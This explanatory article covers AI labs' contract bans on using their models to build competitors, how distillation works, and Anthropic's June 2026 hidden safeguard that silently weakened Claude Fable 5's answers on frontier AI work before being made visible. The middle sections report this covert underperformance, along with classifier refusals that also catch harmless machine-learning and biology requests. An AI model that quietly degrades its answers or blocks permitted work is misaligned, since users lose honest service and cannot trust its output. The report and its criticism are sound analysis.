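# Anthropic's Ban on Building Competing Models with Claude, Its June 2026 Reversal, and Other AI Labs' Terms

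## Distillation and the contract terms that restrict it

Companies that sell access to large language models generally forbid customers, by contract, to use those models to build competing ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has such a ban, as do OpenAI and Google. In June 2026 Anthropic added a further restriction. It gave a new model, Claude Fable 5, a safeguard that made it less useful to people developing frontier language models (the most capable ones), and did not tell those users when the safeguard was active. After protests, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible (Fortune, 2026). The contractual ban predated the safeguard and stayed in the terms. The document Anthropic published with the model, quoted at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), noted that building competing models with Claude "already violates our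 Terms of Service".

Much of the argument over these bans concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the technique as "widely used and legitimate", since labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, but it also accuses three rival labs of distilling Claude without permission. The company's stated worry, repeated in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), is partly commercial and partly that the copies lack comparable safeguards.

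### How distillation works

The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Suppose a developer wants a small model that writes good database queries. The developer first writes or collects thousands of prompts and sends them to the teacher through its API, the interface software uses to send requests to a hosted model and receive output. The teacher returns text answers, and the developer stores each one with its prompt.

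The developer then filters the pairs, removing duplicates, refusals, incomplete answers and, where answers can be checked, wrong ones. A database query that does not run is easier to reject than a bad poem. The remaining pairs form the training set.

In the last step, the developer shows the student each prompt with the teacher's answer. At every position in the answer, the student assigns a probability to the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training software adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's actual token more probable. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling from closed models, includes only the answer in this calculation, so the student learns to answer prompts rather than write them. According to *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), some researchers also train the student on the teacher's written reasoning to improve the student's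 own reasoning.

### Full probabilities and text alone

At each position in a text, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. Someone who runs the teacher on their own machines can record all of those probabilities and train the student to match them, which researchers call white-box distillation. An API customer normally gets only the tokens that the software picked, and so is limited to black-box distillation, which trains the student on those tokens.

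*KDFP* (2026) credits Bucilua and colleagues with introducing distillation in 2006, using data that the teacher generated. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) later introduced the idea of matching the teacher's probabilities in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argued that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers are informative. An image classifier looking at a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but a far larger one than it gives to "carrot", and such ratios reveal how the model generalises. They tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the small network also had to match the large one's probabilities, its errors fell to 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after the researchers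 corrected a single setting that made it too reluctant to answer "3". They tuned that correction on the test set, so the figure is somewhat inflated. The teacher's probabilities for other digits had carried information about what a 3 looks like.

A toy case shows what a student loses when it gets only text. In this case, the student learns to complete the sentence "The soup is …" from a vocabulary of three words. The usual measure of mismatch between teacher and student is the cross-entropy loss, which multiplies the teacher's probability for each word by the negative natural logarithm of the student's probability and adds up the results.

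| Word | Teacher | Student | Loss from full probabilities | Loss from the top word only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.693 = 0.485 | 1 × 0.693 = 0.693 |
| warm | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 × 1.204 = 0.241 | 0 |
| cold | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.161 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.887 | 0.693 |

In the last column, the student's trainer has seen only the word "hot" and must treat it as if the teacher had given it a probability of 1. The two losses have different minimums, so the lower total in this column does not mean that the student matches the teacher better. The loss from full probabilities has a minimum of 0.802, reached when the student's probabilities are exactly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss from the single word falls to zero when the student gives "hot" a probability of 1 and "warm" and "cold" probabilities of 0, which would make it more confident than its teacher.

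The size of the correction also differs. In the simplest version of the formula that Hinton and colleagues derive, the correction to each word's score is the difference between the student's probability and the target. For "hot", that is 0.2 with full probabilities (0.5 against 0.7) and 0.5 with the single word (0.5 against 1). Training on text therefore makes a larger correction, and it keeps raising the score after the student reaches the teacher's 0.7. Hinton and colleagues also flatten the teacher's probabilities before training, using a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so the less likely words count for more.

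The student can still learn from text alone. If the developer sent the same prompt a thousand times, and the software drew words at random according to the teacher's probabilities, about 700 answers would read "hot", 200 "warm" and 100 "cold". The average loss over all thousand would again be about 0.887. The developer gets the same information this way, but one draw at a time, and pays for each draw. In long answers the same position rarely recurs, so the student usually gets a single draw and has to learn from similar positions elsewhere. This is probably one reason why large-scale distillation takes so many requests.

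*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this that distillation with text alone amounts to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the standard way of training a model on example answers. The two differ only in where the text came from, so a provider that wants to forbid distillation has to base its ban on the source of the text or the customer's purpose.

APIs differ slightly in how much they reveal. Most frontier models do not expose the scores behind their probabilities, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). OpenAI is a partial exception. In *Create chat completion*, a page of its technical documentation, it offers developers the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but warns that support depends on the model. On OpenAI's developer forum, one user in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* posted the error message that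 several GPT-5 models returned: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

None of this applies to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run under whatever licence its maker sets. Anyone with the file can compute all of the model's probabilities for any text. The maker cannot watch what they do or close their account, so the licence is its main means of control. Developers also use open-weight models as students. They rarely build a student from nothing, because downloading a model is much cheaper.

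### Alpaca

Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, March 2023) was an early demonstration of how cheap distillation could be, and its makers ran into contract terms restricting distillation. They started with 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers, which they used as examples to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write more instructions and answer them. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500 in API fees. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta had released under a non-commercial licence. The training took three hours on eight graphics processors and would cost under $100 at most cloud providers.

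Five of the student authors then compared answers from the two models without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 won 89. The result is striking for $600, but the test was narrow. It used single instructions, such as writing an email, and the judges had helped build Alpaca. Alpaca had also learned to answer in the style of text-davinci-003, including its brevity, which helps in a test that rewards resemblance. It also named the wrong city as the capital of Tanzania. The $600 covered only the last stage of training, because Meta had already paid for the training that gave LLaMA its general command of language.

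Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research and prohibited commercial use for three reasons: LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms prohibited "developing models that compete with OpenAI", and they had not built adequate safety measures. Because all three reasons supported the restriction, it is hard to say how much OpenAI's terms mattered. LLaMA's licence would have ruled out commercial use of the model anyway. OpenAI's terms are the more likely explanation for the restriction on the data, since the 52,000 examples contain nothing from LLaMA, yet Stanford published them under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows only non-commercial use.

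### Consumer and commercial terms

Terms of service are a standard contract that a provider publishes and a user accepts by ticking a box or starting to use the service. Most customers never negotiate it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for instance, take effect when the customer agrees to them electronically or first uses the service, whichever is earlier. They also incorporate other documents, including a usage policy and a list of supported countries, so the customer's obligations are spread across several web pages.

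Labs commonly offer one contract to individuals and another to businesses and developers. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 8, 2025, cover people using the Claude apps for themselves. The commercial terms cover anyone with an API key and are "not for consumer use". Anthropic may train its models on a consumer's conversations unless the consumer opts out, but may not train on a commercial customer's content. Anthropic also agrees to defend a paying business that followed the terms if an outsider sues over intellectual property, whereas consumers agree to cover Anthropic's losses from claims over their use. Both contracts contain a competing-use clause, meaning any term that forbids using the service or its output to build competing models or products, but the wording differs.

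Both contracts also give the user whatever rights Anthropic has in the output, but owning a text doesn't release the user from a contractual promise not to train a competing model on it. Similarly, a cook can own a recipe book and still be bound by a promise to the seller not to open a rival restaurant with it. Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* states that customers own their outputs but may not train competing models on them.

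### Four questions to ask of a clause

Competing-use clauses are short, and small differences in wording change what a customer may do. Four questions bring most of those differences out:

1. Does the clause restrict the output or the service?
2. Which purpose does it forbid?
3. What does it except?
4. Whom does it bind?

An output restriction limits what a customer may do with the text or code that a model returns, while a service restriction limits what the customer may use the model for. Anthropic's commercial terms contain a service restriction: a customer may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service". That covers an engineer at a rival lab who asks Claude to debug the lab's training code, even if none of Claude's output ends up in the training data. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version effective November 12, 2026, adds an output restriction, a ban on using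 outputs "to train an AI model" without prior authorization. The difference matters for a shop that has used Claude for two years to answer customers' emails and then decides to train a chatbot on the old replies. Under a service restriction alone, the shop could argue that it did not access the service to build a competitor, at least not at the time, but that argument would help it very little under the output restriction.

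A contract may forbid using a model's output to build a *competing* model or to build *any* model. A small program that sorts product reviews into happy and angry doesn't compete with a general-purpose assistant, so a ban on competing models would probably let its developer train it on Claude's output. Read literally, the usage policy requires Anthropic's permission for the same training. Even a ban limited to "competing" models could be interpreted broadly, since a general-purpose model can do a passable job of almost any task involving text, and a provider could claim a great many products as rivals.

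Exceptions are uses that the contract expressly permits although the general ban would otherwise cover them. Some are open to everyone, while others require the provider to approve a particular customer, which makes them much less useful for planning a project. Exceptions can also appear in a different document from the ban. Anthropic's help article, but not its usage policy, lists sentiment analysis tools among the things customers may train on Claude's output, which would reassure the maker of the review-sorter. But the commercial terms do not name that article among the documents that form part of the contract, so a cautious customer would want written permission from Anthropic.

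In principle, a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, but providers try to extend their restrictions further. Anthropic applies its usage policy to the end users of other companies' products that run on Claude, and its commercial terms forbid customers from supporting "any third party's attempt" to build a competitor. A customer who gives a file of Claude's answers to a friend at a rival lab, knowing what the friend plans to do with it, breaks the contract even without training a model. Whether a court would enforce that term is a separate question. If the friend has never opened an account, he hasn't agreed to Anthropic's terms at all. Alpaca's data raised the same problem in 2023, because people could download the 52,000 examples without ever dealing with OpenAI, and the restriction that came with the file was Stanford's.

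## What Anthropic introduced and reversed in June 2026

A competing-use clause deters only customers who take it seriously or expect the provider to catch them. On Tuesday, June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard, a technical measure against customers the clause doesn't deter. Late the next day, it announced a visible safeguard to replace the hidden one.

### The hidden safeguard

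Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners, and as Fable 5, with more safeguards, to the general public. Most of the added safeguards relied on classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests a lab wants to block or reroute. The safeguard for AI development worked differently. Anthropic described it on page 13 of a 319-page system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model. Anthropic has since rewritten that passage, but Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted the original at length.

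Anthropic gave three examples of the work it was targeting. The first was pretraining pipelines, the software that collects and cleans text and feeds it to a model in the first and most expensive stage of training. The second was distributed training infrastructure, which splits one training run across many processors. The third was accelerator design, which means designing the chips. Few organisations do any of this at frontier scale. A team repeating Stanford's Alpaca project would need little help of this kind, since it would only fine-tune a finished model.

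The passage also gave three examples of methods for weakening the answers. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees. Steering vectors are lists of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations as it writes, to push it towards or away from a kind of behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small set of parameters, which would let Anthropic switch in a variant of Fable 5 that is worse at, say, designing chips.

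With any of these methods, the user would get what looked like an ordinary answer from Fable 5. An engineer who asked why a training run kept stalling might receive a plausible suggestion that missed the cause, and could not easily tell whether the mistake was deliberate. In a longer excerpt that thezvi quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". Since the safeguard was designed to make Claude's help less effective, Anthropic probably meant that the model would stay cooperative but do the work less well.

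Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The estimate does not show what share of those organisations' own requests would have been affected, which depends on how much traffic they produced. Assuming that traffic means requests and that all the affected requests came from these organisations, the share would have been 3% if they produced 1% of Anthropic's traffic, and 30% if they produced 0.1%.

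A separate safeguard against distillation was visible from the start. According to the launch announcement, when a classifier detected a request related to distillation, cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry, Anthropic would inform the user and have an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead, which is called a fallback. Anthropic concealed what the frontier-development safeguard did to people who asked for engineering help. The distillation safeguard resembles an output restriction, while the frontier-development safeguard resembles a service restriction.

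### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic wrote in the card that it was worried about accelerating AI development as a whole, though it was uncertain how severe the risk was. It was specifically concerned, as it had explained in a February 2026 risk report, that Claude might help other developers build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's without comparable safeguards. The contractual ban least restrains the developers most willing to break it, and Anthropic argued that a technical measure would avoid accelerating them.

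This is a reasonable argument for some technical safeguard, but not for hiding it. The argument also only partly fits the measure Anthropic described. Anthropic was worried about developers with weak safeguards, but the measure selected requests by type of work, so a careful lab and a careless one asking the same question about distributed training would have received the same weakened answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also cites the safeguard when assessing the risk that Claude might undermine research at another frontier lab that relied on it. It rates this as unlikely, partly because rivals have little opportunity or reason to rely on Claude this way, since the terms forbid it and the safeguards reduce the incentive to use Fable 5 for major AI research. The analysis therefore counts discouraging competitors as a safety measure, which makes it difficult to separate Anthropic's safety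 motive from its commercial one.

Section 7.6 of the card is titled "Welfare concerns with the initial version of our competitive use safeguards". Critics who suspected a commercial motive could point to the phrase "competitive use", although it may simply refer to the ban on competing models in the terms. The section is about Claude's welfare. Anthropic investigates whether its models might have interests that deserve consideration, and it looked for two possible harms while developing the hidden safeguard.

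The first was that early prototypes of the safeguard made deployed copies of Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in their reasoning, and the copies showed what Anthropic calls "apparent distress". The pattern resembled what Anthropic had named "answer thrashing" in an earlier model. Anthropic then tracked the problem through the model's visible behaviour and measurements of its internal activity, and found that the launched version caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without the safeguard.

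The other possible harm was that the safeguard went against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement but still had some objections. All of this is weak evidence about welfare because it depends on Anthropic's own tests and a model's statements about itself, but it is better evidence about the engineering. Anthropic confirms in this section that the hidden safeguard modified Claude's capabilities while it was running, and the prototypes' failures suggest that making a model worse at only one kind of task was not easy.

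### The protests and the apology

Complaints began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics expected a tool either to do what they asked or to refuse openly. Willison objected to "a model that silently corrupts its replies" to questions about chip design, and believed this was the first silent intervention of its kind that Anthropic had announced.

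Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, made the fullest case in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. AI researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues something other than what its users or makers intend. Lambert applied the term to Anthropic's approach, writing that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned AI". He also worried that a company that accepted this could later let a model quietly manipulate a workplace whose work it judged unsafe, though he acknowledged that Anthropic had not done so.

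Lambert's other argument, that Anthropic was inconsistent, is harder to answer. Anthropic had already built classifiers with a visible fallback for biology, cybersecurity and distillation, so he questioned why it did not use one for AI research. He could accept strict safeguards if they all took the same form. Using a hidden safeguard only for AI research, the field in which Anthropic competes, made the measure look like a way to protect its market position.

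Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser in the Trump White House, was more concerned with the damage to safety advocates' arguments. Goldman quotes him as writing that "secret sabotage" strengthened the case that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Ball's point holds whatever Anthropic's motives were, because safety advocates ask the public to trust labs when they restrict a model for safety reasons, and a hidden restriction that also hampers competitors makes that trust harder to justify.

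According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics also feared that the secrecy would prevent academics from benchmarking the model properly. A researcher measuring how well Fable 5 writes training code might have published the score of a deliberately weakened model without knowing it. Even people whose requests never triggered the safeguard had a new reason to suspect it when they got a poor answer about machine learning.

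Late on Wednesday, June 10, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement from Anthropic's developer account explaining the original decision. The company said it had wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, and that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said an invisible safeguard could be narrower and ship sooner, with very few false positives (harmless requests wrongly affected).

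The reasoning makes sense as far as it goes. Suppose a rival lab sends fifty versions of a question about training infrastructure. If a notice appears each time the classifier flags one, the lab learns which wordings get through. Anthropic then has to block a wider range of requests to catch those wordings, including some harmless requests. Without notices, the lab doesn't get this feedback, so Anthropic can block a narrower range.

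But the secrecy would also have hidden mistakes. Users who didn't know that the safeguard had weakened an answer couldn't have reported the error, so Anthropic's claim of few false positives would have depended on its own testing. The secrecy would probably have worked least well against the best-equipped rivals. A frontier lab can time the code that Fable 5 writes and compare it with code from other models, which a doctoral student with one stalled training run usually can't do. The system card had also disclosed the safeguard, so rivals already had a reason to check.

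Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised for "not getting the balance right". In Goldman's report, its spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. The warning is consistent with Anthropic's earlier explanation for hiding the safeguard, since making it visible would mean wrongly blocking some requests.

Many of the critics had asked for exactly that exchange. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert, writing as natolambert, said he could now test Fable 5 in his work and know whether Anthropic was restricting him. He still disliked the restriction, but said the silent manipulation had damaged his trust in Anthropic more than an open limit on access would have. Willison also welcomed the change, though he would rather Anthropic had dropped the whole category of refusals. His objection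 is to restricting AI research at all, so making the safeguard visible does not address it.

### The visible replacement

Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 and listed the changes at the front. It rewrote the description of the safeguard and deleted a footnote about the alignment of models running the earlier version, but kept the welfare section as a record of that version. The examples of targeted work stayed the same, but a classifier would now detect the requests, as it already did for the other restricted fields.

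In the Claude apps, the request falls back to the latest Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 in June, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. In the API, Anthropic by default blocks the request and returns a response that gives the reason and a category. Developers can resend the request to another model or set up the API to do so automatically.

Anthropic has since published more detail in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help article that also covers the later Fable 5.1. Its examples are distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design, and writing kernels (small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. Pretraining pipelines are no longer among the examples, but the list is not exhaustive, so their absence doesn't mean that Anthropic now allows such requests. The classifiers check everything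 the model reads, including attached files and web search results, so a user's document can trigger a fallback even if the question looks harmless. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead.

Developers see the category "frontier_llm". Anthropic's technical documentation page *Refusals and fallback* says this label marks requests that could help develop competing AI models, and acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger it. One reader of Lambert's second post gave a possible example from the first days, saying a classifier had flagged a question about why few people had followed up a 2012 paper on reinforcement learning.

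Anthropic also charges customers for the input when a classifier blocks a request for frontier development before the model has written anything, whereas a cybersecurity refusal at that stage is free. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, so it partly addresses the probing that originally led the company to hide the safeguard.

The charge probably does little to deter short probes, and it falls more heavily on people working with large codebases. Anthropic's sample refusal has 412 input tokens, and Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens at launch, so a thousand probes that long would cost about $4. One blocked request containing 200,000 tokens of a company's code would cost $2, before any discount for text the API had already processed.

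Anthropic justifies charging for these refusals by saying that, as of September 2026, its false positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and frontier development. But its help article says that it blocks a large share of biology questions that could serve either good or bad ends, and does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research. A low false positive rate for biology therefore probably means that the classifier rarely blocks requests Anthropic did not intend to block. It can't mean that nearly all the blocked biologists were doing something dangerous, and the low rate for frontier development shouldn't be read that way about blocked AI researchers either.

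### The contractual ban stayed in place

The passage that caused the protests concerned help with certain engineering tasks, whether the person asking worked for a closed lab or planned to publish the finished model for anyone to download. It contained no clause against open-source models, although people sometimes describe the episode as Anthropic withdrawing one. The safeguard changed how Fable 5 responded and was not a contract term, so Anthropic could alter it without changing its customers' agreements.

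The misunderstanding probably has several causes. Anthropic had cited its terms of service, which contain the ban, in the same passage as the safeguard. Journalists then called the safeguard a policy. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, wrote that Anthropic was walking back a policy that had hampered researchers using Fable 5 "to create competing AI models". Someone reading quickly could conclude that Anthropic now allowed researchers to create competing models.

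The idea that the rule was against open models may come from the people who objected. Lambert accused Anthropic of antagonising first China, then open-weight models and now open AI research, and he expected the episode to rally American developers of open models. His criticism could easily lead someone to believe that Anthropic had written a rule against open models and then dropped it.

Some coverage also confused the hidden version of the safeguard with the visible one. Fortune (2026) wrote on June 11 that Fable 5 "would default to a less capable model" for a researcher building an AI, then reported the reversal. The original safeguard had no fallback, and Anthropic added one only in response to the protests. A US government export control directive issued on June 12 may have added to the confusion. When Anthropic later redeployed the model, it explained that the government had issued the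 directive after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The directive came after the reversal, so it cannot have caused it.

The ban is older than the safeguard and outlasted the safeguard's hidden version. In a copy of the commercial terms from April 2024, Anthropic already barred customers from using its services to train competing AI models without its express approval. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 and corrected it further on June 25, but both times kept the sentence about competing models violating the terms. The technical documentation, which includes information from September 2026, still links the "frontier_llm" category to a restriction in the commercial terms.

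The reversal therefore did not give anyone permission to build a competing model. An engineer at a rival lab who asks Fable 5 about distributed training may now get a notice and an answer from Opus, but using that answer to build a competing model would still break the contract. In the apps, Anthropic's system passes requests it identifies as possibly prohibited to another Claude model, so the arrangement makes more sense as a way to keep the most capable model away from certain work than as a way to enforce the ban.

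### Fable 5.2 and exemptions for researchers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. The introduction to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but not for AI development. Fable 5.2 is also missing from a November version of the documentation on refusals, which covers Fable 5 and 5.1.

That is weak evidence that Anthropic removed the safeguard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, also named only biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted fields in its summary, yet the help article confirms that Fable 5.1 has the frontier-development safeguard. Fable 5.2 probably has it too, most likely in the same visible form. A developer who gets a refusal from Fable 5.2 can check whether the response carries the "frontier_llm" category.

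Outside researchers in other fields have clearer routes to an exemption. Biomedical researchers can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, and security specialists can apply through its Cyber Verification Program. Neither program is for AI research. According to the help article, AI researchers have only the general remedies, which are to report a mistaken block, edit the request or continue with Opus.

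Lambert argued in June that Anthropic should have set up a programme giving academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguard, and that the only valid reason for refusing was the need to know who the customers were. The two existing programmes suggest that Anthropic can check applicants' identities and purposes when it chooses to. Checking would be harder in AI research, though, because an academic who publishes a better training method makes it available to every frontier lab. The 2024 terms allowed Anthropic to expressly approve the training of competing models, but a customer with that approval would still need Anthropic to exempt its account from the classifier.

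## What Anthropic's terms forbid

Whether a customer needs Anthropic's approval to train a model depends partly on which contract they accepted. Anthropic's consumer terms cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of its programming tool, Claude Code, through those plans. Businesses on Team and Enterprise plans, and most developers using the API, accept the commercial terms. Two engineers at the same company can therefore use Claude Code under different bans, if one has a personal Pro plan and the other uses the company's API account. A usage policy applies to both, and a supplement for business customers adds one exception.

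| Document | Effective date | What it forbids | Exception in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer terms | October 8, 2025 | Using Claude to develop competing products or services, "including" any AI model | None |
| Commercial terms | June 17, 2025 | Using Claude to build a competing product or service, including competing AI models | Anthropic's express approval |
| Usage policy | November 12, 2026 | Using outputs to train an AI model | Anthropic's prior authorization |
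| Service-specific terms | – | Nothing further on training | Anthropic's own fine-tuning service |

Both main contracts are older than the June 2026 safeguard. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, captured the commercial and consumer terms on October 21, 2026, and both still carried 2025 dates. Ordinary changes to the commercial terms take effect 30 days after Anthropic posts them, so any posted after that capture would have applied from late November at the earliest.

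### The consumer clause

Anthropic's consumer terms list nine ways in which users may not access or use its services, or help another person do so. One is "To develop any products or services that compete with our Services".

The clause covers products as well as models. Someone who uses Claude to write a coding assistant that runs on another company's model hasn't trained a model, but the assistant may still compete with Claude Code. Anthropic doesn't define "compete", and its definition of the services includes anything else it may offer to individuals, so the clause covers more each time Anthropic launches a service, even if the wording stays the same. The developer of a browser assistant may have become a competitor when Anthropic released Claude for Chrome.

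Neither main contract distinguishes between open and closed models. The consumer terms mention open-source software only because Anthropic's apps may contain it, and the commercial terms don't mention it. Giving a model away does not exempt its developer from the ban, since a free chatbot can draw users from a paid one. But publishing a model's parameters isn't in itself a breach.

Two other items on the consumer list would prohibit most distillation through the Claude apps, even if the resulting model doesn't compete with Claude. Anthropic bans users from harvesting data from its services except as the terms permit, and from accessing them by automated means without an API key or explicit permission. A script that collected 52,000 answers from the Claude website, as many as Stanford's Alpaca team gathered from OpenAI, would probably break both rules.

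### Competing models or all models

After the words about competing products, the consumer clause adds "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". On a narrow reading, this phrase gives examples of competing products, so it covers any kind of model, but only if the model competes. On a broad reading, Anthropic treats every model as a competitor, so users may not use Claude to train any model.

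Ordinary usage favours the narrow reading, because "including" normally introduces members of the group just named, which here is products that compete. The broad reading would also ban uses that Anthropic is unlikely to want to ban. A statistics student on a Pro plan who asked Claude for help with a model that predicts bicycle rentals would be in breach. So would someone who asked for help with a spam filter, because the phrase also covers "algorithms". Anthropic markets Claude for education and coding, where people often ask for this kind of help.

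The broad reading has some support in the text, though. Anthropic wrote "competing AI models" in its commercial terms, so its lawyers knew how to limit the phrase and chose "any" for consumers. The consumer clause also ends with a ban on reselling the services. Reselling access to Claude isn't developing anything in the usual sense, which suggests that Anthropic uses "including" to extend the general ban as well as to illustrate it. If so, the mention of training a model could also extend the ban. This isn't decisive, because a reseller does offer a service that competes with Anthropic's.

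The narrow reading is still the better one, but a user who relies on it takes a risk. Courts often interpret an unclear term against the company that wrote it, which would help a consumer. Business customers can't count on this, because Anthropic's commercial terms provide that neither side counts as the drafter. The commercial terms also provide that "including" is "not limiting", so the ban isn't limited to the examples that follow the word. The consumer terms have no such rule. Even with one, Anthropic could object to competing products missing from the list, but it would remain unclear whether the ban covers a listed model that doesn't compete.

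### The commercial clause

The terms for business customers are clearer about models. Section D.4 of Anthropic's commercial terms bans using Claude to build a competitor, and gives training "competing AI models" and reselling the services as examples. The clause probably doesn't stop a hospital from using Claude to help build a model that spots billing errors, since Anthropic sells nothing that such a model would replace.

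The commercial clause goes further than the consumer one in other ways. It covers attempts (a customer "may not and must not attempt to"), so a failed training run can still be a breach. Anthropic also forbids customers to "duplicate" the services. That could cover a student model trained to imitate Claude closely, although the word more naturally suggests copying the whole service. The services include related tools and documentation, so a rival who studied Anthropic's technical documentation to build a competing API would arguably be in breach without sending Claude a prompt.

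The ban is also hard to reconcile with the permission at the start of the same contract, which lets customers use Claude "to power products and services" for their own users. A start-up that sells a coding assistant built on Claude is doing just that, but its assistant competes with Claude Code. The terms don't define where the permission ends and the ban begins. Even if Anthropic hasn't objected for two years, the start-up can't treat that as approval, because under the contract a party doesn't waive a right by delaying its use.

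The clause restricts what customers may use Claude for, regardless of who they are. An employee of a rival lab could use Claude to draft a press release or check the payroll without breaking D.4, as long as the work is unrelated to building a competing product.

Some individuals in Europe may not get the clearer commercial wording even when they use the API. They contract with Anthropic Ireland, whose consumer terms of October 8, 2025 cover API keys "when used by individuals". Anthropic's European consumer terms of September 28, 2025 use the same phrase about "any" models as the American ones. A hobbyist in Lyon with an API key is therefore probably bound by the ambiguous consumer clause, while one in Chicago is bound by the commercial clause.

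### Ownership of the output

Anthropic gives users its rights in Claude's output under both contracts, but on different conditions. In the consumer terms, it assigns those rights "Subject to your compliance with our Terms", so a user who breaks the competing-use clause may not receive them. Anthropic could then argue that it still owns the answers in the user's training file. That argument works only if Anthropic had rights in the output in the first place, and the terms leave this open by assigning its interest "if any".

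The commercial terms contain the same condition, but they also say that, to the extent the law permits, Anthropic agrees that the customer owns its outputs and disclaims any rights it receives in those outputs. Neither statement depends on the customer's compliance. Anthropic would therefore have trouble claiming to own a business customer's training data, and would do better to rely on the customer's promise in D.4.

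That promise is weaker against a customer who finds a new use for old answers, which Anthropic addresses in its usage policy.

### The usage policy

The usage policy is the only one of the four documents that mentions distillation by name. Under the heading "Do Not Abuse Our Platform", Anthropic lists "model scraping" and "model distillation" as examples of the unauthorized training it bans. Both main contracts incorporate the policy, so the ban applies to both consumers and businesses.

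The ban covers any model, so the hospital would need authorization to train its billing model on Claude's answers, even though D.4 probably wouldn't prohibit it. The two rules don't contradict each other, because a customer can comply with both by getting authorization first, but in practice the customer has to follow the stricter one.

The policy's lists of prohibitions all begin with "using our products or services to", so the full rule bans using the services to use outputs to train a model. A business that has closed its account could argue that the rule doesn't cover it because it no longer uses the services. This argument is weak, because customers nearly always train models on their own or rented machines, and a rule limited to training inside Anthropic's services would forbid almost nothing. A business also couldn't rely on the heading to argue that training a small classifier is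 hardly platform abuse, because the commercial terms provide that section titles "will not be interpreted".

The training ban is probably older than the November 2026 version of the usage policy. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts five versions since September 2023. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications of existing rules. Its opening summary mentions influence operations, weapons, surveillance, health and finance, physical actions, and abuse of the models, but not training.

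Anthropic did change when it can suspend customers. According to Rijo, the September 2025 version let it suspend customers if it learned that they had violated the policy, and the new version lets it do so if it suspects a violation. The change matters for distillation because Anthropic can see a customer's prompts but not what the customer does with the answers, so it may rarely have more than a suspicion. A business customer could insist on the somewhat higher standard in the commercial terms, which require Anthropic to reasonably believe that a customer is breaking the rules before suspending access. Suspension may be the penalty customers have most reason to fear, since the same contract limits most damages to twelve months' fees.

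Under the policy, running into an automatic block "does not by itself indicate a violation", so a researcher whose question triggers the frontier-development safeguard has not necessarily broken any rule.

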